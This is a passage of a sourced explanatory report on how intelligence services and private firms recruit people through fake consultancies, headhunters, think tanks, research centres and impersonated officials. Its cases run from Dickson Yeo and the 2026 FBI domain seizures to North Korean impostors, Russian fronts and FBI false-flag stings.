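The success rate also depends on what counts as success. At least one applicant wrote a report, but none of the three recruits is known to have given Yeo anything classified. The rate may hardly have mattered to the principal. Bill Evanina, then head of the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, told the Financial Times that such approaches were cheap and carried little risk, and that "all they need is one person to fall for the pitch".

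### The disclosure that Yeo planned

An operative eventually told Yeo to get classified information from the Army officer and offered him more money if he could turn the officer into a permanent source. Yeo flew back to the United States in November 2019, intending to ask the officer for the information and to tell him that he was working for the Chinese government.

The statement contains no reason for this second part of the plan, and it is unclear whether Yeo or his handlers thought of it. Probably the consultancy could not provide cover for requests for classified documents. A client in Korea might well pay for an essay on Afghanistan, but a Pentagon officer would know that no honest client asks for classified documents. Safo's false flag had limited what he could ask of Baumgarten in the same way. Yeo could also draw on his own experience, because he had kept working after the supposed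 think tanks turned out to be an intelligence service.

Yeo's own case was a poor guide to the officer's, though, because Yeo sympathised with China and nothing in the record suggests that the officer did. Yeo also lacked the kind of hold that the KGB had over Baumgarten. He had only an unclassified report and a bank transfer. American intelligence officials told the Financial Times that accepting money was often the point of no return, because the recruiter could then use it for blackmail. An officer with undeclared foreign income might have given in, but he might also have gone straight to Army investigators and told them, fairly plausibly, that he had believed the consultancy was real. Yeo was presumably relying on his friendship with the officer to persuade him to cooperate.

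FBI agents met Yeo at New York's JFK airport on 7 November, before he could speak to the officer. The statement of offense says only that law enforcement stopped him, questioned him and eventually arrested him. More detail came out at the sentencing hearing. The agents had asked for a voluntary interview, and Yeo declined and went to board a flight, but then changed his mind and came back to talk to them. According to his lawyer, he was still free to leave the country at that point, and within hours he was "completely truthful". That probably explains how prosecutors knew about the conversation he had planned to have with the officer.

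How the FBI found him is not public. The statement does not mention a complaint from an applicant or a recruit, nor does it say that the real consulting firm whose name he had borrowed had any role in his arrest. We therefore cannot tell which check, if any, exposed him.

The case is good evidence that some clearance holders will write for a client they cannot identify. It doesn't show that they would also give such a client secrets, because Yeo planned to reveal whom he worked for when he asked for secrets.

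### The sentence and the return to Singapore

On 24 July 2020, Yeo pleaded guilty by video link to acting in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. The charge carries a maximum penalty of ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Singaporean National Pleads Guilty*. It suited the facts because it depends on whom a person serves, whether or not the information is secret.

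On 9 October Judge Tanya Chutkan sentenced Yeo to 14 months in prison. Prosecutors said the usual term for such a crime was 30 months, but asked for 16 because he had cooperated. Chutkan told him his crime was not a momentary lapse, because he had passed information to China for four or five years. She went two months below the prosecutors' request because Covid-19 was spreading and she saw no purpose in keeping him in a Washington jail. He had already served 11 months. China's foreign ministry said that it was "not aware" of the case and that American agencies were exaggerating Chinese espionage "to a point of paranoia".

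The United States deported him in December 2020, and Singapore's Internal Security Department arrested him on 30 December. It held him from 29 January 2021 under the Internal Security Act, which permits detention without trial, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Order of Detention Under the Internal Security Act* (2021).

The department found that he had done much the same at home in Singapore, where he set up a front company, advertised for writers on social networking sites and told people that his handlers' questions were "research topics" for foreign clients. The department does not name the company, which may have been the firm from the American case or a second one. On his handlers' instructions, he also applied for sensitive government jobs where he could have collected the information himself, but nobody hired him. The department concluded that he had passed on no classified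 information about Singapore. Its interviews with people he had approached largely confirmed his account. That is some evidence that he was also candid with the Americans, but it does not support his figures for the résumés.

Singapore released him on 14 December 2021 under conditions, and the minister can detain him again if he breaks them. The method is still in use. In *Safeguards to prevent foreign actors from using Singapore-based institutions* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026), the minister, K Shanmugam, reported that more recruiting websites were posing as Singapore-based organisations and that most of these sites were set up overseas.

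## How do today's fake consultancies and headhunters operate?

Dickson Yeo ran his fake firm under his own name and flew to the United States to meet people, but the recruiters described in the Five Eyes bulletin of 3 June 2026 hide their identities and can do almost everything online. The bulletin, whose full text is in the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, divides the process into stages, from a job advertisement to payment for reports. It names no companies and describes no individual cases, so the stages summarize what the five agencies think usually happens. They can be compared, to some extent, with an FBI case that became public a week later and with the accounts of people whom such firms contacted.

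### The advertisement and the trial report

A recruiter begins by advertising for a foreign policy or defence analyst on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The recruiter doesn't have to search for candidates, because applicants identify themselves and send their work history. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the agencies consider job advertisements a newer method, which intelligence services and third parties working for them now use at scale.

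The recruiters then rank the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. People with security clearances are the obvious targets, but the agencies also list academics, journalists, freelance writers and think-tank staff, who may know officials. As in Yeo's case, the résumés themselves are useful. Max Lesser has traced many of these firms for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that takes a hard line on China. He told Cybersecurity Dive that Beijing may learn something about the inner workings of the US government from a government employee's résumé alone.

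Some recruiters skip the interview, and the others hold it online. Interviewers may ask applicants whom they know in government, and may ask military applicants about their role, their unit's activities, and their home base or ship. Few of these questions sound strange in a job interview, where candidates expect to discuss their last job. Candidates also want to make a good impression, so they probably reveal more than they would to a stranger who asked the same questions in a bar.

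The candidate then writes a trial report on a subject such as China's relations with another country, defence in the Indo-Pacific or international trade. An honest consultancy might ask for the same thing, and a competent analyst could write it from published sources. The agencies call this stage "initial testing" but do not say what it is for. Presumably it shows the recruiter how much the candidate knows and whether he delivers on time. It may also get him used to taking the firm's money before anyone asks for anything improper.

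Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon employee, told CNN that someone claiming to work for a Malaysian think tank called MRDA approached him in January 2025. He received $1,200 for writing a report, which he said used only public sources. His account appears in News Made Clear's *CNN reports possible new website link in FBI inquiry* (2026), a summary of a CNN investigation published in November 2026. Rebekah Brown of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital espionage, considered MRDA inauthentic and probably connected with China. But she said the group had found no conclusive digital evidence of a link to the Chinese government, so Bryant may never learn whether he wrote the report for Chinese intelligence.

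### The client who wants more

After the trial, the recruiter tells the recruit that the client needs more privileged information for any further reports. Much of the deception depends on never naming this client. Real firms pay former officials to advise investors and often keep the investor's name confidential, so an anonymous client is not suspicious in itself. Anonymity also lets the recruiter ask for a wider range of things than the false flags of the Cold War allowed. Safo could ask Baumgarten only for things that West Germany might plausibly want, whereas a recruit today doesn't know what the anonymous client might want. If a request seems excessive, the recruiter can blame the client and stay on good terms with the recruit.

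Yeo planned to drop this story and tell the Army officer whom he served when asking for classified information. Canada's own guidance accompanying the bulletin describes recruiters who may never reveal this, because their silence lets the recruit plausibly deny knowing. It also describes a version of the scheme in which the recruit travels abroad to meet the "clients", who are in fact intelligence officers.

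The recruiter usually moves the conversation eventually to a supposedly more secure platform, such as an encrypted messaging app. A recruit may take this for ordinary business discretion. But the job site can no longer see the conversation, so it is less likely to notice a pattern in the recruiter's messages or warn the people receiving them.

Recruits earn between a few hundred and several thousand dollars a report, and the recruiter may offer more for increasingly sensitive material. The money comes through services such as PayPal, Wise and Western Union, or in cryptocurrency, often from the account of someone the recruit has never met. This hides the principal from anyone who examines the recruit's bank statements. It is also one of the few signs the recruit can see that something is odd, because a consultancy would normally pay from its own account.

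### The 13 seized websites

On 10 June 2026 the FBI seized 13 internet domains belonging to websites it believed were fronts of this kind. A judge had authorised the seizures five days earlier after finding probable cause, a much lower standard than proof of guilt. An FBI agent set out the evidence in an affidavit. According to the Justice Department, the people behind the sites began creating them in November 2023. Most posed as consultancies, with names such as Centrik Global Consulting and Pulse Wave Global, but one was called the "Gulf Peace Foundation".

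The operators advertised posts such as "Senior Analyst" and "International Affairs Consultant" on LinkedIn, Upwork and several smaller job sites. One advertisement offered "Jobs for Ex-Military Personnel". The firms said openly, in the advertisements or on their websites, that they wanted current or former US government and military employees to advise unnamed clients. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the websites were based in Arizona, New York, Germany and Britain, which probably refers to the location of their servers. The operators themselves were abroad.

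The operators of the 13 sites invented some of their firms' staff and generated photographs of them with AI. For other staff, they stole the identities of real people, so an applicant who looked up a name might have found a real career. They also copied text and photographs from real companies overseas, according to CNN's Holmes Lybrand in *FBI seizes over a dozen websites*. Yeo had borrowed only the name of one American firm and otherwise relied on his own academic record.

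They were also careless about it. One site used the names of characters from *Anchorman*, a 2004 comedy about television newsreaders. Lybrand reports that Ron Burgundy and Brick Tamland appeared as satisfied customers, while FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China's Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026) describes the names as those of the firm's staff, though both accounts rely on the same affidavit. Either way, anyone who knew the film could have recognised the names. There is no public information on whether this site won any recruits, but the operation as a whole did, so at least some applicants did not check very carefully or did not mind what they found.

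Recruits signed contracts and confidentiality agreements, which the Justice Department believes were meant to make the firms look legitimate. The confidentiality agreements may also have given recruits a respectable reason not to discuss the work with colleagues, who might have recognised the pattern from a security briefing.

The affidavit describes seven unnamed people whom the operators recruited. The recruiters asked them for papers on subjects including US-China relations, Iran, and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and pressed them for "exclusive" or "insider" information. The operators paid them through online accounts in the names of fictitious people. According to FDD, they funded PayPal payments from foreign bank cards and overseas accounts. They also used cryptocurrency, which the FBI says was meant to hide their identities and the source of the money.

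### Who were the operators working for?

The FBI believes that the operators were acting for the Chinese government "wittingly or unwittingly", so it does not claim that they knew whom they were working for. Someone might have hired them to commission reports for an undisclosed customer, in which case the false-flag operation had recruited them too.

They denied that any foreign government was involved. The denial is weak evidence either way, since operators would probably make it whether or not they knew of any such involvement. China's embassy told Reuters that the espionage allegation was fabricated.

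The public evidence for Beijing's role is weaker than official statements suggest. In the announcement of the seizures, Roman Rozhavsky, who heads counterintelligence at the FBI, attributed the fake companies to China's intelligence services without the affidavit's qualification. The job postings did deal with topics that interest the Chinese government, as the Justice Department says, but many other governments and oil traders also want to know about American policy on Iran. The FBI may well have better evidence in the redacted parts of the affidavit or in classified files.

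The seizures were based on three alleged offences: conspiracy to bribe current and former public officials, identity theft and international money laundering. Prosecutors could prove all three without proving who received the reports, whereas Yeo's offence depended on whom he worked for.

### Jobs for people who had just lost theirs

Nearly 378,000 people left 22 major US federal agencies in 2025, while the same agencies hired about 127,000, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited by News Made Clear. Some of those who left had specialist knowledge that few private employers need, and suddenly had to earn a living from it.

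A March 2025 Reuters story, republished by Firstpost, described a network of companies, found by Lesser, that was seeking laid-off government workers through Craigslist, LinkedIn and other sites. According to ASIS International's *Adversaries Lineup to Recruit Former Government Workers*, FDD traced the network to Smiao Intelligence, a Chinese company that FDD said had created websites for four fake firms named Dustrategy, RiverMerge Strategies, Tsubasa Insight and Wavemax Innov. Wavemax, which claimed to be in Singapore, advertised "a warm invitation to those affected by recent layoffs", according to Voice for Tibet's *Need a Job?*. A Chinese embassy spokesperson in Washington told Reuters that China was unaware of any of these entities.

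Lesser told Reuters that the companies "could be" concrete evidence of a recruitment effort that American intelligence had recently described. His caution was reasonable, because a Chinese company that sets up foreign-looking firms to hire former officials may be working for an intelligence service, collecting business information, or hoping to sell what it collects to any buyer.

Better evidence that spies were deliberately seeking the unemployed comes from the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, which investigates crime and espionage involving the US Navy. In a 2025 document that CNN reviewed, it reported that at least one foreign intelligence officer had told an asset to create a company profile on LinkedIn, post a job and pursue federal employees who had marked themselves "open to work". In April the National Counterintelligence and Security Center publicly warned that foreign intelligence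 entities, particularly in China, were posing as consulting firms, corporate headhunters and think tanks to recruit current and former officials (NCSC, 2025).

These operations began before the layoffs. FDD (2025) found a second group of fake consultancies, with some websites dating from 2021, and called it the Foresight Network after one of the firms. The 13 seized domains also belong to a scheme that was recruiting people by 2024. The layoffs gave recruiters more people to target and a topical line for their advertisements, but it is unknown whether more people were recruited as a result.

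Someone calling himself Keven Lee, of a firm named Foresight and Strategy, offered to pay a former State Department official for an assessment of Venezuela, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* (2026). FDD's research had already mentioned both Lee's name and the firm's. The official, who had held a national security post, spoke anonymously to warn others who had left similar jobs.

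Venezuela came up again when a man claiming to be a Singaporean business consultant approached a staff member of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which investigates Beijing's activities. He offered the staffer $10,000 for information about the committee's work, and also wanted insights into American policy on China and trade. He said he represented a Hong Kong firm, Nimbus Hub Strategic Consulting. The New York Times reported the offer in May 2026. According to FDD (2026), the committee authorised the staffer to keep talking to him to learn how suspected Chinese spies work. The offer was well above the usual rate in the Five Eyes bulletin, which suggests either that the recruiter valued a serving insider highly or that he never expected to pay.

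Both fronts asked about Venezuela, so their questions might have come from the same source, as Yeo thought his handlers' questions did. But Venezuela was then a major concern of American foreign policy, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

### The headhunter

A fake headhunter has an advantage over a fake consultant because people know that headhunters act for someone else, and don't expect them to name the employer in a first message or know much about the work. In November 2025, MI5 alerted the British Parliament that Chinese spies were using LinkedIn to target lawmakers, and identified two profiles of purported headhunters.

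Recruiters were already using the headhunter persona in 2017, when a Chinese national posing as one contacted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, on LinkedIn, according to FDD (2025). In 2019 a court sentenced Mallory to 20 years in prison for espionage, The American Bazaar notes, a far more serious outcome than in any of the consultancy cases above. His case also suggests that the invented job may matter only for the first few messages.

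### How unclassified reports become useful

These firms pay many writers who have no access to secrets. The Five Eyes agencies explain that an intelligence service can combine unclassified information about policy, military strategy and installations with more sensitive reporting. Current and former FBI staff similarly told CNN they thought unclassified reports could together reveal weaknesses in American security policy, according to *CNN* (2026), a summary in the Russian business daily Kommersant.

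In an invented example, a navy wants to know how many of a rival's destroyers could sail at short notice, but has no source who can tell it. A retired maintenance officer writes a paid report on why refits run late and includes some typical delays. A trade journalist writes another and mentions that one shipyard has lost a third of its welders. An engineer applies unsuccessfully for a job, mentioning in her résumé that she will be fitting a new radar to a particular ship until March. None of them has disclosed a secret, but someone who reads all three documents can estimate which ships are out of action and for how long, then check the estimate against satellite photographs of the yard.

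Combining reports also lets the intelligence service check them. If five former officials who have never met give the same answer to the same question, the answer is more likely to be right. If one disagrees, he may be mistaken or may know something the others don't, and either way the service has learned whom to ask next. This may be why Yeo's contacts sometimes all gave him the same task.

An insider's opinion can make a report valuable even when every fact in it is public. Newspapers cover what a government has announced, but a former official can judge which announcements her old colleagues take seriously and who wins when two departments disagree.

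It is unclear how often the method produces useful intelligence. The agencies have a reason to stress the danger, because they must persuade people that harmless-looking work can do harm, and they have published no example of an adversary assembling a picture this way. Some of the reports are probably padded news summaries, and an intelligence service that pays $1,200 for one of those mainly gets an introduction to its author.

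### How many people, and what did they hand over?

The most quoted figure on scale comes from MI5. In October 2023 its director general, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Because this figure counts approaches, it does not show how many people replied or supplied anything, and an unanswered LinkedIn request matters little.

The American figures are even harder to interpret. Contractors who do classified work for the US government filed over 26,000 reports of suspicious contacts in fiscal year 2022, according to Air University, the US Air Force's education centre. Only some of those reports involved social media, and some of the contacts will have been innocent.

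Lesser has identified more than 100 suspicious websites by comparing hosting records, server settings and shared web content. He cautioned that the list could contain false positives, though IBTimes' *FBI Shut Down 13 Suspected Chinese Spy Websites* (2026) presents them in its headline as more than 100 other sites targeting Americans. Such evidence can be ambiguous, as with a site from CNN's investigation that belonged to a supposed firm called Aspirify Consulting. For more than a year, the site had shared an internet address with one of the 13 domains that the FBI seized, and the two had similar email settings. That is suspicious, but unrelated websites often share a server. A company in Singapore's register has nearly the same name as the supposed firm, but it may have nothing to do with the site.

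Most of the domains that Lesser exposed in November 2025 stayed active for months, according to Polish journalist Urszula Lesman's *Chińscy szpiedzy wykorzystali zwolnienia Trumpa. CNN ujawnia wielką operację*. Lesser told CNN that the 13 seized domains were only a small part of the total. New sites keep appearing. Within a month of the seizures, a social media question from Bill Hayton, a China specialist, led Lesser's centre to another group of suspicious consultancies, whose websites all dated from 2026, according to FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026).

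Much less is public about what the recruits provided. One of the seven people in the FBI's affidavit sent a report to a contact at Rightinfo, one of the seized sites, in 2024, but Lybrand found it unclear whether any of the seven shared classified material. The Five Eyes agencies say they have identified people who took part in such schemes, and that some lost their jobs or clearances and some faced prosecution, but they give no numbers. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) also reports that the approaches have had results. The public record therefore supports the claim that fake firms can get experienced officials to write reports for pay, but it offers little evidence that the firms themselves obtain secrets.

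All of this evidence comes from operations that somebody noticed, so it probably leaves out the most successful fronts, and the ones it includes are probably clumsier than average. Lesser's method finds sites that share servers or text, so it will miss an operator who builds each front separately. CNN interviewed 12 people whom suspected recruiters had contacted, but it could speak only to people who had become suspicious or had been told about the deception. Recruits who still believe in the consultancy have no reason to call a journalist, and those who know the truth have good reason not to.

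The bias can also work in the other direction. Security agencies and research institutes attract attention by finding threats, and few people check whether a shabby consultancy with a dead website was merely a failed business. The public record is one-sided because Western agencies publish what they learn about China and keep quiet about their own recruiting. When China's embassy in London rejected the June bulletin, it accused the Five Eyes of espionage around the world, according to CPO Magazine. That is a good reason not to assume that only China uses fake firms, though it does not rebut the allegations.

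## What other disguises are used, from researcher to government?

China's government makes much the same complaint about foreigners that the Five Eyes make about China. In May 2023 Chinese security officers raided Capvision, a consultancy that connects paying clients with industry experts, and state television said that foreign institutions were using such firms to obtain state secrets. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, has since warned citizens about foreigners who pose as recruiters, consultants or researchers and pay for information. These warnings offer little proof. Capvision was a real firm with real clients, and Beijing had its own reasons to discourage foreigners from studying the Chinese economy.

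Investigators have linked similar deceptions to North Korea, Russia, Iran and Israel, and the FBI and private companies use them too. Recruiters have posed as scholars, investors, headhunters and security officers. Each disguise relies on a different kind of trust, and what recruiters get from people varies with the disguise.

### Scholars and journalists with a few questions

In October 2022 a suspected North Korean spy emailed Daniel DePetris, an American foreign affairs analyst, to commission an article. The sender posed as Jenny Town, the director of 38 North, a think tank that studies North Korea. DePetris contacted Town with follow-up questions and learned that she had not asked him for anything, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal as *North Korean Cyber Spies’ New Tactic* (2022).

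The hacking group that researchers suspect, known as Thallium or Kimsuky, had long written to such people to steal their passwords or infect their computers. James Elliott, of Microsoft's threat intelligence centre, told Reuters that in January 2022 the group also began simply asking for the information it wanted. In one email, the impostor asked how China would react to a new nuclear test. Someone posing as a reporter for Kyodo News, a Japanese agency, asked a 38 North employee how the war in Ukraine affected North Korea's thinking. In March 2023, Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that a group it calls APT43 was using the same approach while posing as Voice of America, the US-owned broadcaster, according to Insurance Journal's *North Korean Hackers Posed as NY Times, Voice of America Staff* (2023).

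Microsoft identified several experts who had sent information to the impostors. Town said some analysts had delivered full reports or manuscript reviews before they realised what had happened. They had not been careless by the standards of their profession, since analysts routinely comment on each other's drafts and take calls from reporters they have never met. Yeo's handlers had taught him to look for people who were in debt or unhappy at work, but someone posing as a colleague doesn't need a target with either problem.

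An impostor doesn't need much money either. About three weeks after the 38 North email, another impostor posed as DePetris and offered people $300 to review a manuscript on North Korea's nuclear programme, and also asked them for the names of other possible reviewers. Elliott said the hackers never paid anyone and never meant to. The North Koreans apparently got their papers for nothing, unlike the consultancies in the FBI's affidavit, which had to pay.

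When an impostor uses a real person's name, that person can deny having written the messages. The impostor posing as Town copied her full signature, but some of the messages came from an address ending in ".live" instead of ".org". In one exchange the impostor included the real Town in a reply, so she could see the impersonation herself. An email program could not easily have stopped the messages, because they often contained no malicious link or file.

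It is harder to say what North Korea gained. DePetris is a newspaper columnist whose opinions anyone can read, but he guessed that the North Koreans wanted candid views to help them understand where American policy was going. An expert may well be franker with a colleague than in print. Elliott said the attackers were having "a ton of success", but he seems to have meant that people replied. North Korea's embassy in London did not respond to Reuters, and the country has denied involvement in cybercrime.

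Others besides North Korea use this disguise. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a small group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese, mostly during mainland Chinese business hours. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) reports that they had generated messages posing as employees of three organisations concerned with geopolitics, and that some of the messages resembled attempts at social engineering, which means tricking people into giving something away.

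### The sailor and the maritime researcher

Wenheng Zhao, a petty officer at a naval base north of Los Angeles, sold far more sensitive material to a man who, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, was a Chinese intelligence officer posing as a maritime economic researcher. West Hawaii Today's *U.S. Navy sailor sentenced to over 2 years in prison* reports that the man told Zhao the information was for research that would inform investment decisions.

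Between August 2021 and at least May 2023, Zhao sent the supposed researcher information, photographs and videos of naval exercises, operations and facilities, including plans for a large American exercise in the Indo-Pacific that gave the location and timing of naval movements. Zhao received nearly $15,000 in 14 payments, averaging a little over $1,000. The published accounts do not mention Zhao asking for proof of the researcher's identity. Zhao held a security clearance and had received routine training on how hostile states approach people like him.

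A maritime economist might want to know how busy a port is. He would have more trouble explaining why he needed to know where the Navy's ships would be next month, although a shipping investor could conceivably care. Yeo had planned to drop his cover when he asked for secrets, but Zhao's recruiter obtained non-public military plans and, as far as is known, never gave up the story about research. Zhao was receiving $1,000 every six or seven weeks, so the story may not have needed to be very convincing.

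Zhao pleaded guilty in October 2023 to conspiracy and to receiving a bribe. A judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison and fined him $5,500, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 2 Years in Prison*.

### A research centre that did real research

The North Korean impostors needed only a few emails, but Russian operators built an entire institution in Latin America. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described the operation, which it called "Dark Clark", in October 2026. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one part of it, the Social Research Center, presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region.

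Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, recounts how the operators used the name "Mia Clark" to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published by the centre, many of them original research, and concluded that the staff apparently "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". Nothing public shows what they asked Mia Clark before they took the job. The centre described the work accurately and misrepresented only the employer, and a salary and a growing list of publications would have reassured most people.

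The centre's purpose is puzzling, because the operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and articles about the Indian diaspora don't help with that. But the researchers also interviewed experts, according to the operators' internal memos described in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators may have been building credibility for later use, since a centre with a respectable body of work could approach people who would ignore an unknown website.

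In August 2026, OpenAI exposed another front, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. Its list of affiliates included at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, but none of the three had ever heard of it, according to the council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Much of the institute's research was apparently copied. An email to anyone on the list would have exposed the institute. The Social Research Center was harder to expose this way because its researchers were real people who sincerely believed in it.

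OpenAI identified the operators as Russian because they wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian, appeared to be in Russia, and used software to hide their location, since OpenAI does not allow access from there. It also found signs of a connection with Politology, an organisation that grew out of the network of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, but could not confirm it. One sign was that the operators had claimed credit for work previously linked to Politology, including an invented story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. That is weak evidence, because OpenAI also caught them telling their superiors about successes that weren't theirs.

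### Investors and admirers for hire

A recruiter may also work for a private client rather than a state. In November 2017 The New Yorker reported that Black Cube, a private intelligence company run largely by former Israeli intelligence officers, had been working for the film producer Harvey Weinstein's lawyers. One of its operatives approached the actress Rose McGowan, who was writing a memoir and would soon publicly accuse Weinstein of rape. The operative used the false name Diana Filip and claimed to work for Reuben Capital Partners, a London wealth management firm that did not exist.

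Filip said her firm was starting a campaign against workplace discrimination against women, and offered McGowan $60,000 to speak at its opening gala. Filip secretly recorded at least four of their meetings. The cause probably appealed to McGowan more than the fee, since she cared about it a great deal. Filip's pitch was closer to the KGB's approach to Baumgarten than to a job advertisement. A spokesperson for Weinstein denied that he had targeted anyone, and Black Cube said that it never discusses its clients and always obeys the law.

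West Face Capital, a Canadian investment firm, alleged that in 2017 Black Cube operatives invited its current and former employees to interviews for jobs that did not exist, to draw out confidential information for a business rival's lawsuit. The interviews resemble those in the Five Eyes bulletin, but a company trying to win a lawsuit may need only a few meetings, in which case the front only has to last for weeks.

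### Job sites that may be traps

Some recruiters may want only the recruit's name. *I Spy With My Little Eye* (Rozmann, Koksal and Bock, August 2024) describes a network of more than 35 Farsi websites that posed as human resources firms connected with Israel. The firms had names such as Optima HR and VIP Human Solutions, and their sites displayed Israeli flags and city landmarks. They openly invited people who had worked for Iran's intelligence and security organisations to apply, promising excellent pay and privacy. Similar Arabic sites addressed military and intelligence personnel in Syria and in Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement allied with Iran.

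Applicants filled in a form with their name, date of birth, home address, education and work experience. Rozmann and colleagues, who worked for Mandiant, judged with high confidence that the sites served the Iranian government, which could use the answers to find people willing to help its enemies. If so, an Iranian officer who applied for a job with Israel was reporting himself to his own government. He had no good way to check who ran the sites, since secret services do not normally confirm who their recruiters are. Nobody knows how many people filled in the form, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Operated Fake Human-Resources Firm to Root Out Unfriendly Spies, Researchers Say*.

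The attribution is now in doubt. In March 2025 Google added a notice that it was reviewing the assessments "in light of new evidence", which it did not describe. Earlier, the journalist Adam Rawnsley investigated similar sites for The Daily Beast but could not establish who ran them. The cybersecurity expert Amin Sabeti told him they were an Iranian "honey trap", while others had publicly suspected the Mossad.

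A later campaign makes the Israeli explanation more plausible. In *Digital fragments unveil online campaign to flip Iranian nuclear scientists*, Poulson examined Persian-language Google advertisements that ran around the time of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Some led to a project called Blue Message, which described itself as a recruitment centre for "esteemed personnel and employees" of Iran's security agencies. VIP Human Solutions had described itself in almost the same words years earlier, so either the same people wrote both descriptions or one copied the other.

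Many social media users suspected that Blue Message was an Iranian trap too, and its operators acknowledged on their sign-up page that readers might think so. But one of the advertisements sent people straight to the Mossad's official website. Iran would gain little from that, because applicants' details would go to the Mossad. This is decent evidence that Israel was behind the 2025 advertisements, although it doesn't show who ran the older sites. Other advertisements in the same set offered well-paid, tax-free jobs at international consulting firms that apparently did not exist. If Israel placed those as well, it was using a disguise that Western agencies now warn about.

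This was false-flag recruitment only if Iran ran the human resources sites and posed as Israel. If Israel ran them, only the firms were fake. An applicant would have seen the same page in either case, and would have learned who was behind it only after applying.

Few people seem to have trusted Blue Message. When its operators polled their followers on X about how many people had contacted them, most respondents chose "no one".

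### Officials who give orders

The recruiters described so far offered money, a job or a professional conversation, but a recruiter who poses as an official can give orders. The operators of Dark Clark tried this in Peru, where they posed as a regional education authority and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine. According to Lautman, the emails included instructions to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

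Some schools obeyed and sent back photographs, according to the operators' own reports. Those reports were often boastful, but a Peruvian newspaper independently covered one such event. After a Polish outlet reported it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country, NPR reports. The schools received no pay and apparently no threats. Nothing suggests that they called the authority to check that the instruction was real, and a head teacher has little reason to verify an odd but harmless order from above.

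Fear gets people to do much worse things. In the second half of December 2024, people in Moscow, St Petersburg and other Russian cities attacked bank branches, cash machines, police cars and government offices with petrol or fireworks. Many told the police they were following instructions from callers who claimed to be from the FSB (Russia's domestic security service), the police or a bank. In the typical account, the caller first talks someone, often a pensioner, into handing over their savings. The caller then says they can get the money back, or help catch the thieves, by setting fire to a particular building.

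When some of the people they called asked for proof, the callers themselves sent photographs of forged identity cards and official letters. An earlier, similar wave hit army enlistment offices in the summer of 2023.

Russian officials blame Ukraine's intelligence services. The evidence may be unreliable, because the suspects faced long prison sentences and had good reason to say they had been deceived, and Russia is at war with Ukraine. Telephone fraudsters who only want money are also common in the region. But it is unlikely that so many elderly people with no criminal record began burning down banks in the same fortnight by chance.

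Ukraine makes the same accusation against Russia. Its security service, the SBU, has warned that Russian recruiters phone Ukrainians claiming to be from the SBU. They accuse a person of some offence against the state and offer to clear him if he carries out a secret task, which can turn out to be arson or delivering a bomb. In both countries the recruiter claims to work for the recruit's own government, so the recruit doesn't have to feel he is betraying anyone and may think he is doing his duty.

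### When the FBI plays the foreign power

The FBI also poses as a foreign government to people who want to betray their own. Nigel West called this method a last resort, and the FBI's operation against Earl Pitts, one of its own agents, is the sort of case he had in mind. Pitts had sold secrets to Moscow from 1987 to 1992 and then stopped. In 1995 the FBI persuaded the former Soviet diplomat who had first put Pitts in touch with the KGB to call at his home with a visitor from Moscow, who in fact worked for the FBI. The diplomat's presence made the visitor convincing, because hardly anyone else knew of the diplomat's connection to Pitts. Over the next 16 months Pitts supplied the supposed Russians with documents. He was sentenced to 27 years in prison in 1997.

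In September 2009, an undercover officer posing as a Mossad agent telephoned Stewart Nozette, a scientist who had worked on American satellites and held high-level clearances. They met the same day at a hotel in Washington. Nozette had been a paid consultant to an Israeli state-owned aerospace company, and he told the officer that he had always assumed the company was a front and that he was already working for the Mossad. He wanted money and an Israeli passport, and over the following weeks he left classified information in a post office box. A court sentenced him to 13 years in prison. Prosecutors did not accuse Israel of wrongdoing.

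In his remark about the company, Nozette supplied his own, entirely wrong explanation of why the Mossad would call him. This suggests how easily a recruit can do part of the recruiter's work.

Nathan Laatsch needed even less persuading. He was an IT specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, where he worked with the division that watches for disloyal employees. In early 2025 he wrote to a friendly foreign government and offered it classified information because he did not share the values of the American administration. The FBI learned of the offer and began an operation in March, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. An undercover agent then replied to Laatsch, posing as a representative of that government.

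No stranger should have known about Laatsch's email, so a reply to it would have looked authentic. He copied out classified material and left it on a thumb drive in a park in Virginia. He wanted citizenship of the other country in return, and after his arrest an official accused him of offering secrets to get it, according to Nextgov's *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (2025). He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and faces up to life in prison at his sentencing in January 2027, Belmore's *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (2026) reports.

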